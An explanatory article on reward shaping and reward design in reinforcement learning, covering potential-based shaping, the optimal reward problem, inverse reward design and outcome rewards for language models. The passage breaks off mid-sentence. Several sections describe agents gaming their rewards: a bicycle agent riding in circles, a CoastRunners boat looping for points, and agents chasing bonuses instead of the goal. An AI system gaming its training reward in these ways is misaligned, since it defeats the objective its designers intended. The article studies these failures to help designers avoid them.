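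This suggests that potential-based shaping conveys a belief about the task rather than a preference about how to do it. The designer's motive can still be a preference. For example, someone who dislikes tyre marks on carpet could give carpeted cells a low potential. The robot would at first underrate the carpet, but if the carpeted route were shorter, enough experience would correct the mistake.

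Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, describe many shaping rewards in similar terms, including some that aren't built from potentials. They argue that a reward for being near the goal makes up for an agent's overly pessimistic initial estimates of those states, and that a penalty for risky states makes up for overly optimistic ones.

### Good and bad guesses

The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. In the corridor, this value is 0.91 at the start and 1 in the cell before the exit. With this potential, every step toward the exit has a training reward of 0 and any other move has a negative reward, so the robot can find the exit by looking one step ahead.

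A designer who doesn't know the true values can estimate them. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives the example of a grid where each move earns a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction about 80 per cent of the time. The suggested potential is minus the Manhattan distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, because the distance divided by 0.8 is roughly the number of moves left. For a task with flags to collect in order, the suggested potential depends on how many flags remain. Both potentials reflect the designer's beliefs about how long the task will take, and experience can prove those beliefs wrong.

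Wiewiora warned that a poor potential can slow learning. If the starting Q-values are below the true ones, the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are above the true ones, the agent is optimistic in the same way as R-max, and in tasks without randomness the time grows polynomially.

Even the potential in the corridor, which measures the remaining distance correctly, has this problem. Suppose the robot always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and first pushes against the end wall. It gets 0.01, while every untried action still has a Q-value of 0, so it keeps pushing the wall forever. In Wiewiora's other version, the robot starts with an estimate of −1.0 for every action, learns that pushing the wall is slightly better than that, and tries nothing else. Occasional random steps would help most if they came early. With a learning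 rate of 1, a single step forward gets a higher Q-value than pushing the wall only if it comes within the first 11 pushes.

The theorem still holds here, since going to the exit is the best policy under the training reward (1.91 against 1.00), but the robot doesn't discover this.

### What other changes preserve

Designers may want to preserve more than the best policy, or may be content with less. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function leave various results unchanged. Their results concern a fixed task with a finite number of states. They also pointed out that real algorithms often miss the best policy, so it may be wise to preserve the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then proved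 that two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by a combination of three changes:

- adding a potential-based shaping reward
- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- redistributing an action's reward over its possible outcomes without changing the average.

As an example of redistribution, suppose a robot on a slippery floor succeeds in 80 per cent of its attempts to step forward. A reward of 1 for each successful step is worth the same on average as a reward of 0.8 for each attempt.

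| What stays the same | Potential-based shaping | Positive multiplication | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of best policies | yes | yes | yes |
| Ranking of all policies | yes | yes | yes |
| Softmax policy based on the best Q-values | yes | no | yes |
| Q-values | no | no | yes |
| Return of every complete run | only if the potential is 0 at the start | no | no |

Redistributing reward is safe only while the dynamics stay the same. On a floor where half of all attempts succeed, a reward of 1 per successful step is worth 0.5 per attempt, which no longer equals 0.8. Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking on both floors.

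This kind of shaping can still change how parts of a run compare. Under the exit reward alone, three steps toward the exit and three pushes against the wall are both worth 0. With the potential added, they are worth 0.32 and 0.03. If someone uses the shaped reward to judge unfinished runs, those judgements will include the designer's beliefs about progress.

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless in a task that never ends, because it is equivalent to giving every state the same potential. But in the corridor, a constant of 0.1 per step would make staying inside forever worth 10 and going to the exit worth 1.87. The equivalence fails here because the exit must have a potential of 0, so it can't have the same potential as the other cells.

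### Potentials that change, and rewards for novelty

The proof can also accommodate a potential that changes during training. Earlier proofs had assumed that each state's potential was fixed, a limitation that Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, set out to remove. If Φ(s, t) is the potential of state s at time t, the shaping reward for a step that begins at time t and ends at time t′ is

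F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t).

A designer or a learning program can revise the potential during training, and the terms still cancel if the number subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same as the number added when it arrived. Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't carry over, because starting estimates can't include later revisions.

The theorem is harder to apply to novelty bonuses because they depend on the agent's whole experience. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that intrinsic rewards may change which policy is best because they don't have to be potential-based.

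*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives a method for converting such rewards and proves that the converted reward leaves the best policies unchanged in episodic tasks. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that the method in effect subtracts all the intrinsic reward the agent has accumulated at the last step of an episode. If a robot has earned novelty bonuses of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, and γ is 1, its last step includes a deduction of 0.85. A longer paper from later in 2024, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, develops a more general family of conversions and proves that it includes every potential-based reward that is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged.

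Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling all of the shaping reward at the end of an episode, because what an agent learned in one episode is still useful in the next. They instead let the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced since training began. For example, the potential could be the number of different states the agent has ever visited.

They prove that this preserves the best policies in the long run if the potential is bounded and never falls. The potential can then rise by only a limited amount over all of training, so eventually no policy can raise it by more than a tiny amount in one episode. At that point, chasing the bonus can no longer outweigh a real difference in the task reward. The proof doesn't specify when this happens, and until then the agent may well act just to earn the bonus.

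The researchers illustrated the result with 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10 per pull. The potential was the number of different levers tried so far, and γ was 0.9. Once the agent has tried 50 levers, pulling a familiar one gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 50 − 50 = −5, and pulling a new one gives 0.9 × 51 − 50 = −4.1, so the shaping favours new levers. Once it has tried all 100, every lever gives a shaping reward of −10, so the shaping no longer favours any of them. In 32 runs, a deep Q-learning agent with this potential tried more levers on average than one without it, and still learned to pull the right lever every time. Another agent, which got a bonus for varying its recent actions, kept switching between the right lever and the others because that earned it more in total.

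Their second example is Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must first drive up the opposite slope to build up speed. It gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal or 200 steps have passed. The researchers trained a PPO agent ten times with each of several shaping rewards. Rewarding the car's distance from the bottom of the valley got it further uphill early on, but it then learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using that distance as an ordinary potential stopped this and preserved the best policy, but it didn't help the car learn. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the deductions for rolling back down may have discouraged it from climbing. The car learned to reach the goal sooner with a potential based on the *greatest* distance reached so far in training, which has no such deductions.

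Both potential-based versions therefore left the task unchanged, as the theorem guarantees. But only one was useful, because its potential better matched what the car had to learn.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Whatever reward an agent is trained on, it may not learn the best policy if training stops early. With value clipping, a hint that was too low could keep the robot out of the better side of a corridor however long it trained. Enough exploration corrects such a mistake under potential-based shaping. But if training ends before the robot has explored the better side, it will keep going to the worse one, even though the better side has the higher return under both the task reward and the training reward.

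Wiewiora's proof treats each Q-value as a separate entry in a table, but a neural network generalizes from one state to others. A shaping reward can therefore affect what the network learns even if it doesn't affect which policy is best. Still, because shaping shifts every policy's expected return from a given start by the same amount, any improvement in expected training return from that start is an equal improvement in expected task return, even for an imperfect learner.

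Potential-based shaping can influence which of two equally good policies the robot adopts, though it can't make the robot give up any return for the designer's preference. More training may not remove this influence. In the maze with a carpeted and a bare route of equal length, both routes are optimal under the task reward and remain so with any potential. But the potential can affect which one the robot finds first, and the robot gains nothing by switching. If the designer gives the bare floor higher potentials to protect the carpet, the trained robot may well avoid the carpet, and the theorem still holds.

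Many shaping rewards used in practice don't take the potential form. Farama's distance reward depends on the robot's position at each step, and nothing is subtracted when the robot moves away. Some advice is also hard to express as a number for each state. "Keep the exit on your left" describes what to do, so the designer would have to translate it into how good it is to be in each place. Other researchers have extended the theorem to potentials that depend on the action as well as the state, which makes such advice easier to express. The agent then has to add the potential back to its Q-values before choosing an action, because the shift can now differ between actions.

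Designers may also avoid potential-based shaping because they want the extra reward to change the best policy. A penalty for using energy should make a robot accept a slower route if it saves enough power. If the designer converted that penalty into a potential-based reward, the robot would have no lasting incentive to save power.

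## When the training reward and the designer's objective differ

Designers add an energy penalty to change which policy is best. Other added rewards change the best policy unintentionally, and the agent then gets a high training reward in a way that defeats the designer's objective, which researchers call *reward hacking*. But a training reward that differs from the objective can also be useful. In one experiment, a simulated animal whose score depended only on eating did best when its reward also included a penalty for thirst.

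### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Randløv (1998) described the balancing part for a Danish physics magazine in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each time step, the agent received the angle, speed and acceleration of the bicycle's lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. The only reward was a penalty for falling over.

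In one training run, none of the first 151 rides was longer than 7 metres. Across 40 agents, learning to stay upright for 1,000 seconds took an average of about 500 falls. Most time steps had no penalty, but early in training the agent fell within a few metres, so it learned something from every ride. Randløv noted that the trainer only has to specify which states are good and which to avoid, and needn't know the right action in any of them.

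The goal was 1,000 metres away, so a beginner was very unlikely to reach it by chance. The designers therefore added shaping. According to FF's Notes' *Reward Shaping* (2021), a page of study notes, the agent got a positive reward for progress towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. As a result, riding in a circle earned more reward than going to the goal.

As with the forward bonus in the corridor, the agent can collect a reward for the same progress repeatedly. Suppose the bicycle earns 1 for each metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing when it gets further away. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 10 metres takes the bicycle 20 metres closer and then 20 metres further away, so it earns 20. A lap is about 63 metres, so the bicycle can earn as much as it would by reaching the goal if it rides 50 laps, or about 3.1 kilometres.

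Discounting helps only if it is fairly strong. With a discount factor of γ per metre and no separate reward for arriving, circling is the better policy whenever γ is above about 0.9996. At 0.99 the straight ride earns more, but a reward at the goal would be discounted to 0.00004 of its size when viewed from the start, so the agent would have almost no reason to aim for it. The more direct remedy is to deduct 1 for each metre the bicycle moves away from the goal, as a potential-based shaping reward would.

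The designers believed that getting closer to the goal was progress, which was true on open ground, and they did not want the bicycle to ride in circles. It circled because the reward deducted nothing for riding away from the goal, so the circling did not reflect a false belief or a preference of theirs.

Randløv and Alstrøm solved the problem of riding to the goal. About twenty years later, Le and Chung showed that a more advanced learning algorithm could train a single agent to balance and reach the target without shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm's need for shaping therefore depended partly on the algorithm they had.

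### Points instead of winning

Reward hacking can also happen without a shaping reward. In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described an agent playing *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. *Inverse Reward Design* recounts that the boat looped in place to collect points instead of winning the race. Points and winning may well go together when a designer chooses the reward, but a loophole can let the agent earn points without winning. The same paper mentions a textbook example, a vacuum cleaner that ejects collected dust so that it can collect it again.

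In both examples, the fault lies in the task reward, since neither uses shaping. Adding potential-based shaping wouldn't help, because it preserves the optimal policy, which may be to keep looping.

A more capable agent can make such a fault worse. An agent that never discovers the loop has to collect its points along the course, so its score remains a reasonable measure of how well it races. The score becomes misleading once an agent is good enough to find and exploit the loop.

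*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* is about the extreme case, in which pursuing a proxy for the designer's preferences ends in catastrophe. Its argument assumes that human preferences are too complex to write down in full, that the agent pursues a fixed proxy, and that the agent is capable enough to reach outcomes where the proxy and the preferences differ greatly. The bicycle example didn't meet the conditions for lasting harm, since the designers could see the agent riding in circles and change the reward.

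### How designers arrive at a reward

Shi and Knox (2026) say in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that even experts commonly write rewards by trial and error, citing Knox et al. (2023) and Booth et al. (2023). They list three frequent faults: reward hacking, redundant terms, and agents whose behaviour reflects different preferences from people's. Redundancy can be hard to notice. If a driving reward penalises both total trip time and waiting at lights, a minute at a red light counts twice, although the designer may never have decided that waiting at a light is worse than any other delay.

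Designers use trial and error partly to find out what they want. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives the example of a self-driving car that is rewarded for reaching its destination and penalised for crashing. The car then drives on the shoulder, because nothing in the reward discourages it. The designer adds a penalty for this, and may next have to decide whether to penalise speeding or changing lanes too often. Each revision brings the reward closer to the designer's objective, but only for behaviour that somebody has observed. If the test roads have no shoulder, the designer won't discover that the penalty is missing.

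Shi and Knox also criticize shaping directly, arguing that added rewards tend to carry biases about how people think a task should be done, when they should motivate the outcomes people intend. This criticism is mainly about the designer's beliefs. For example, rewarding a chess program for capturing the queen reflects an opinion about how to win, and a program that follows that reward too closely might capture the queen and lose the game.

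Sorg uses the same chess example to make the opposite point. A program rewarded only for winning gets very little feedback, so a reward for taking the queen may help it win more often, even though the designer doesn't care about queens. Whether it helps depends on the size of the reward and how well the program plays without it. Singh, Lewis and Barto tested this kind of trade-off by trying thousands of rewards on the same agent.

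### A penalty for thirst

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) starts from an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but an animal's brain rewards it for things such as eating and exploring, which only contribute to reproduction. The paper models this with a *fitness function*, which scores the agent's whole life and represents the designer's objective, and a separate reward function, which the agent learns from and which is the training reward.

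The agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid, divided by walls into four rooms connected by gaps. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners vary from one life to the next. The agent can move in four directions, though a move sometimes fails. It can also try to eat or drink, which works only where the food or water is.

Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking relieves its thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. Even if the food and water corners are only five moves apart and no move fails, thirst returns during about four trips in ten, so the agent has to keep going back for water to eat regularly.

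The researchers gave the agent a reward that depended only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so each reward function consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1. They tried 3,240 such functions. For each, they trained agents by Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration for lifetimes of 75,000 steps and averaged the fitness over many lifetimes. They also tried several learning rates and exploration rates, and kept the best result for each reward function.

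The table compares the best reward they found with the fitness the designer counts.

| Agent's condition | Fitness per step | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The larger reward for being fed while thirsty looks odd, but this condition is rare. The agent can't eat when it is thirsty, so thirst has to return in the same step as the meal. Singh and colleagues ignored both fed conditions and defined the thirst penalty as the difference in reward between the two hungry conditions, here 0.04 per step.

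Every reward that beat the best reward without a thirst penalty penalized thirst. Only a narrow range of penalties helped, and performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but the agent then ate too little.

A rough calculation suggests why the size of the penalty matters. After a drink, the agent stays free of thirst for ten steps on average. With a penalty of 0.04 per step and the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, a drink is worth about 0.37, somewhat less than the 0.5 for a typical meal. With a penalty of 0.4, a drink would be worth about 3.7, more than seven meals, and the agent would have good reason to stay near the water.

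The penalty helps by rewarding the agent as soon as it drinks. Without it, the agent has to discover that drinking allows it to eat several steps later, and Q-learning passes that information back only one step at a time. A Q-learning agent with unlimited time could learn this from a reward given only for eating. But in a lifetime of 75,000 steps, the agent misses meals while it learns.

Part of a good reward's advantage was unrelated to thirst. A reward of zero for everything except eating did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because it has no negative numbers, which encourage exploration by making untried actions look better. For a fair comparison, they let the rewards without a thirst penalty use any two numbers, one for being fed and one for being hungry. The best reward with a thirst penalty still led to significantly more eating (p < 0.00001).

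The search program selected the penalty for thirst because agents trained with it ate more. Nobody in this experiment wanted the agent to drink for its own sake. The researchers only included thirst among the things a reward could depend on, because they correctly believed it might matter.

### Opening empty boxes

The second experiment uses the same grid, with two boxes in place of the food and water. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the food escapes unless the agent eats it in that step. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 per step. As before, only eating adds to fitness.

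The researchers tried about 54,000 rewards, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of each box. In one version, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and the boxes contained food throughout. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so it could not increase its fitness during that time. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper on the same experiment, gives the best rewards for both versions.

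| Condition | Food throughout | Food only in second half |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

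In the version with food throughout, opening a box earns a positive reward even if the agent fails to eat. In the version where food appears only at step 10,000, opening a box reduces the hunger penalty from 0.05 to 0.01 for one step. This led the agent to practise finding and opening boxes while they were empty, and it ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. An agent with the best reward based only on eating had to learn at that point that opening boxes leads to food.

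The agent with the best reward also ran back and forth between the boxes. The researchers had set the closing probability so that an open box takes ten steps on average to close, which is usually longer than the trip to the other box. An agent rewarded only for eating mostly waited near one box. As with thirst, some rewards went too far in the other direction. Agents with these rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time, but often opened a box without taking the time to eat.

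The reward function rewarded the agent for opening boxes, but the designer's score counted only meals, and opening the boxes was preparation for eating later. An observer who saw only the first 10,000 steps would correctly conclude that the agent had been trained to open boxes, but couldn't tell from its behaviour what the designer wanted.

### Rewards for limited agents

The general problem is to choose the training reward that leads a particular agent to the best results by the designer's standard. Researchers call it the *optimal reward problem*. If A is the agent, R the set of candidate rewards and F the designer's score for a whole history h, then the optimal reward is the r in R that maximizes

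average of F(h), where h is what happens when A learns from r in an environment drawn at random from those it may face.

The average covers both the choice of environment and chance events within it. The best reward depends on the agent as well as the task, so the best reward for a slow learner may not be best for a fast one.

If the candidate rewards include a direct copy of the designer's score, then by definition the best of them can't do worse than the copy. Finding out whether another reward does better, and by how much, requires experiments.

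The largest difference comes from an experiment in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated bird looking for worms. The world has three corridors of three cells each, with a worm at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when they are in the same cell, and it has no record of which corridors it has recently searched.

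At each step, the bird updates its estimate of where each action leads and computes the best policy for that estimate. The researchers considered rewards of the form

reward = b₁ × (1 if fed, otherwise 0) + b₂ × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. An action it took on the previous step earns nothing from the second part, while one it hasn't taken for 50 steps earns 0.98 × b₂. The table gives the results for lifetimes of 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 runs.

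| Reward | b₁ (eating) | b₂ (neglected actions) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With a reward that exactly matched the designer's score, the bird ate about one worm in its life. After finding food at the end of one corridor, it expected to find more there. But no new worm could appear in that corridor until the bird had eaten one somewhere else, and it hadn't learned to look in the other corridors because it had never found food there. Random movement worked better because it didn't rely on this false expectation. Rewarding neglected actions worked best because it sent the bird round all three corridors in turn.

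The bird's way of learning doesn't let it remember which corridors it has searched, and the added reward compensates for this. A program that did remember could do well if it were rewarded only for eating. The bird's memory never improves, so it needs the added reward for its whole life.

Potential-based shaping couldn't have corrected this. It shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so an agent that always computes the best policy for its current estimate would make the same choices without it. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* concludes more broadly that a guarantee about the best policy is of limited use to an agent that can't reach that policy. The researchers also note that the influence of such shaping fades with experience. In the box experiment, it would have had to last until the food appeared.

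Sorg develops the same idea for designers of artificial agents. He distinguishes a *designer reward*, which evaluates the agent, from an *agent reward*, which guides its learning. He argues that a designer benefits from separating them when the agent is *bounded*, meaning its limits keep it from performing well with the designer reward. An agent without such limits could use the designer reward.

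Which change to the reward helps depends on the agent's limitation. If an agent can't plan far enough ahead to see the benefit of exploring, Sorg gives it a reward for visiting places it is uncertain about. If its model of the world is unreliable in some places, a penalty for going there can improve its performance, much as anxiety keeps people out of situations they handle badly. The designer's objective doesn't treat either kind of place as good or bad in itself.

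This also means a reward can become outdated. If a designer gave the bird a memory but left the reward unchanged, the bird would still get most of its training reward from neglected actions. It might then explore more than it needed to, and the bonus that once helped it eat more worms could cause it to eat fewer.

### What the search takes for granted

These results depend on being able to search for the reward. In the thirst experiment, running even one lifetime for each of the 3,240 candidate rewards takes 243 million steps. In the boxes experiment, one lifetime of 20,000 steps for each of 54,000 candidates takes more than a billion. The averages required many lifetimes and several settings of the learning algorithm. Such a search is feasible on a simulated grid of 36 cells but would be infeasible for a robot that learns in the real world. The researchers presented the search as a demonstration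 of what good rewards look like and did not claim it was efficient.

Sorg later designed an algorithm that adjusts the reward during the agent's lifetime, which removes the need for thousands of separate lifetimes. At each step, it estimates how a small change in the agent's reward would affect the return measured by the designer's objective, then changes the reward to increase that return. The extra computation per step is proportional to what the agent already uses.

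A search also needs candidate reward functions with different scores. If none of them led the agent to eat, all would have a fitness of zero and the program would have no basis for choosing. The designer therefore still faces a version of the sparse-reward problem, searching over reward functions rather than routes. This version is easier because the researchers limited the rewards to a few relevant features, such as hunger, thirst and the state of the boxes. They chose which values to try for the boxes after experimenting with various rewards.

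The most important assumption is that the designer can score any history correctly. In these experiments, the researchers defined success as the number of meals eaten, and the program counted them. If they had cared about the animal's comfort instead, the search would have found an excellent reward for the wrong objective. Sorg explicitly assumes that designers understand their own preferences and want the agent that best satisfies them. He treats finding out what those preferences are as a separate problem.

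### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* addresses that separate problem, in which the agent is capable but the designer makes mistakes. The designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind, and it works in those. The agent then meets a situation the designer didn't think of, where following the reward literally may be disastrous. The paper proposes that the agent interpret the written reward in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

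In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The training map contains only dirt, grass and the target, and the reward works well on it. The robot later encounters lava, but the reward doesn't penalize crossing it because the designer never thought about lava.

The paper describes a reward by weights, one for each feature of a route, such as the number of grass cells. Write w for the true weights, v for the weights the designer wrote down, and φ for the average features of the routes the robot takes on the training map when it follows v. The model assumes that the probability of a designer writing v is proportional to

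exp(c × w·φ),

where w·φ is the true reward for those routes and c expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. A designer who disliked grass would be unlikely to write a reward that sends the robot across the lawn. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, then gives the probability of each possible w:

P(w given v) ∝ P(w) × exp(c × w·φ)/Z(w).

Here P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the written reward, and Z(w) is the sum of the exponential term over every reward the designer could have written.

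The training map has no lava, so the lava feature is zero on every route there, and the true weight for lava affects neither the exponential nor Z. If weights of −1, 0 and 1 were equally likely beforehand, they remain so afterwards. The robot has therefore learned something about grass but not about lava, even if the designer gave lava a weight of zero.

The robot's route depends on how it plans. Suppose a short route is worth 0.9 but crosses one lava cell, and a longer route over dirt is worth 0.7. A robot that uses the written lava weight of zero chooses the short route. So does a robot that averages over the three possible weights, because their average is also zero. The paper instead has the robot plan for the worst of the three weights. With a lava weight of −1, the short route is worth −0.1, so the robot takes the longer one.

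The researchers applied the same method to a kind of reward hacking. On the training maps, two sensors always gave matching readings of the terrain. On the test maps, some cells produced the target's reading on one sensor and grass's reading on the other. A robot that maximized the reward as written could head for these cells. The robot that inferred the true reward allowed for the possibility that the designer might have meant either sensor, so it went to a target that registered as one on both.

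In these simple tests, the method reliably avoided the problems. A harder version gave the robot only 50 noisy measurements per cell, with no feature for lava. The designer's reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. When the researchers fitted the reward directly to the measurements, the robot avoided lava about as well as in the simple tests. It did much worse when a program first labelled each cell as grass, dirt or target and the designer's reward used those labels. The labels aren't a weighted sum of the measurements, so the robot had to both find a weighted sum that fitted the intended behaviour and work out how uncertain to be about it.

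The researchers point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They suggest using the robot's uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question. The method also requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of the features it considers. It assumes that designers' mistakes follow a simple random pattern, but real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. The experiments used rewards generated by a program, and the researchers left tests with people for later work.

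A thirst penalty makes the agent go back and forth between food and water. This behaviour suits a designer who cares only about meals, and also one who wants the agent to stay free of thirst. In a world where the agent must drink to be able to eat, the penalty alone may not be enough to tell which designer wrote it. A test in a world where thirsty agents can eat would distinguish the two, because only the second designer would want the agent to leave its food for a drink.

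### Starting from objectives

Shi and Knox propose a procedure that would make the designer's objectives explicit before anyone writes a reward. The designer lists everything they want from the task, then repeatedly asks why each item matters until the answers are things that matter in themselves. For a driving task, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both turn out to be ways of saving time, while avoiding tolls is a way of saving money. This removes some of the designer's opinions about how to do the task, so a car rewarded for saving time can drive through traffic if that is quicker.

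Most of these objectives can't be measured directly, so the designer has to choose proxies for them. Shi and Knox suggest trip duration in seconds for time, and peak acceleration or jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) for collisions. Acceleration and jerk can miss some collisions, since a car that always brakes gently can still hit a parked bicycle at walking speed. When an agent might exploit a proxy, they recommend using several, chosen so that the agent can score well on all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wants.

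The designer next draws a diagram of which measurements cause which others, and gives each a penalty for being included in the set. A program then selects the set with the lowest total penalty that covers the measurements the designer cares about. A measurement is covered if it is in the set or if all its direct causes are covered. For instance, distance and average speed together cover trip duration. The program can find this set quickly by solving a minimum-cut problem on the diagram.

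This rule preserves information, but the reward also has to combine the measurements correctly. Shi and Knox use a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of distance and speed equals duration, which is distance divided by speed. The designer would have to add that quotient as a separate term or measure duration directly.

The last step sets the weights by asking a person to compare hypothetical outcomes. Suppose one trip is ten minutes shorter and another is two points higher on a comfort scale. If the person prefers the shorter trip, the weight on a minute saved must be at least a fifth of the weight on a comfort point. Each answer excludes part of the remaining range of weights. If the program chooses questions that cut this range roughly in half, the number of questions it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

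The procedure guarantees that the answers never contradict one another, because each question concerns weights that earlier answers have left open. But people sometimes give answers that no fixed set of weights would produce, for example because they care about comfort only on long trips, and the procedure can't detect this because it never asks the same question twice. Shi and Knox also assume that the designer can work out the causal diagram and that suitable measurements exist for every objective. Their paper presents the method and its theory, but no experiment in which people use it.

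A reward derived this way may still be too sparse to learn from. If so, Shi and Knox allow the designer to add shaping terms from earlier in the causal diagram, if the budget permits. For example, a car that rarely completes a trip could be rewarded for something that leads to completing one. The designer is adding a hint again, but the diagram now records which objective the hint is supposed to serve, so other people can check whether it does.

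## Sparse and step-by-step rewards in language models

Designers add shaping terms when a reward is too sparse to learn from, yet some language models have learned a great deal from one reward at the end of each answer. A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question and the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is a whole answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, so a model that picked tokens at random would practically never solve a maths problem.

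Reinforcement learning works because it starts from a model that already gives correct answers to many questions a reasonable probability. The model learns to do this during *pretraining*, when it is trained to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Reinforcement learning can then make those answers more likely, but researchers disagree about whether it does anything more.

### One reward for a whole answer

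*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company used an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final result. A program compared the model's final answer with the known correct answer, or ran its code on test cases. The model earned a second reward, weighted equally, for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. This approach is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR.

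During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The reward was very sparse by the usual measure, because an answer could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to twice that. But about one attempt in six already succeeded before training.

The starting model mattered a great deal. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which didn't improve meaningfully on the AIME, but models with 32 billion or more did. Size can't be the only factor, because a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in maths also improved over about 10,000 updates and ended well ahead of GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. The smaller model's head start in maths probably made up for its size.

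### Groups of 16 attempts

DeepSeek used a policy-gradient method called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model writes 16 answers to each question, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average)/standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If 1 answer in 16 is correct and all 16 get the same format reward, the correct answer has an advantage of 3.87 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.26. If 8 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each incorrect answer has an advantage of −1.

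If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the question from that group. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups with a success | Groups where all 16 succeed | Groups that teach something |
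|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 0.0% | 14.9% |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 0.0% | 81.5% |
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.9 | 100.0% | 18.5% | 81.5% |
| 0.99 | 100.0% | 85.1% | 14.9% |

At a success rate of 0.001, the model needs 63 groups on average, or about 1,000 answers, to produce one success. At one in a million, it needs 62,500. DeepSeek's run went through its questions only 1.6 times, so if the model's success rate on a question was 0.001, it had at most a 3 per cent chance of ever producing a correct answer to learn from.

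The network can still improve on such a question if it generalizes from others. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, nevertheless regard these all-failed groups as a serious limitation, because the questions that most require new methods provide no reward signal.

### What the base model contributes to exploration

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, 2025) worked out how much a good *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning, reduces the search. For each possible response, they divide its probability under the best policy by its probability under the base model. The largest of these ratios is the *coverage coefficient*, C. If a question has one good response, which the best policy gives with probability 0.8 and the base model with probability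 0.001, then C is 800. C is roughly the number of responses the base model has to write before a good one turns up.

The best policy here maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. With β for the strength of the penalty and R for the highest possible reward, Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm in their framework must sample at least about

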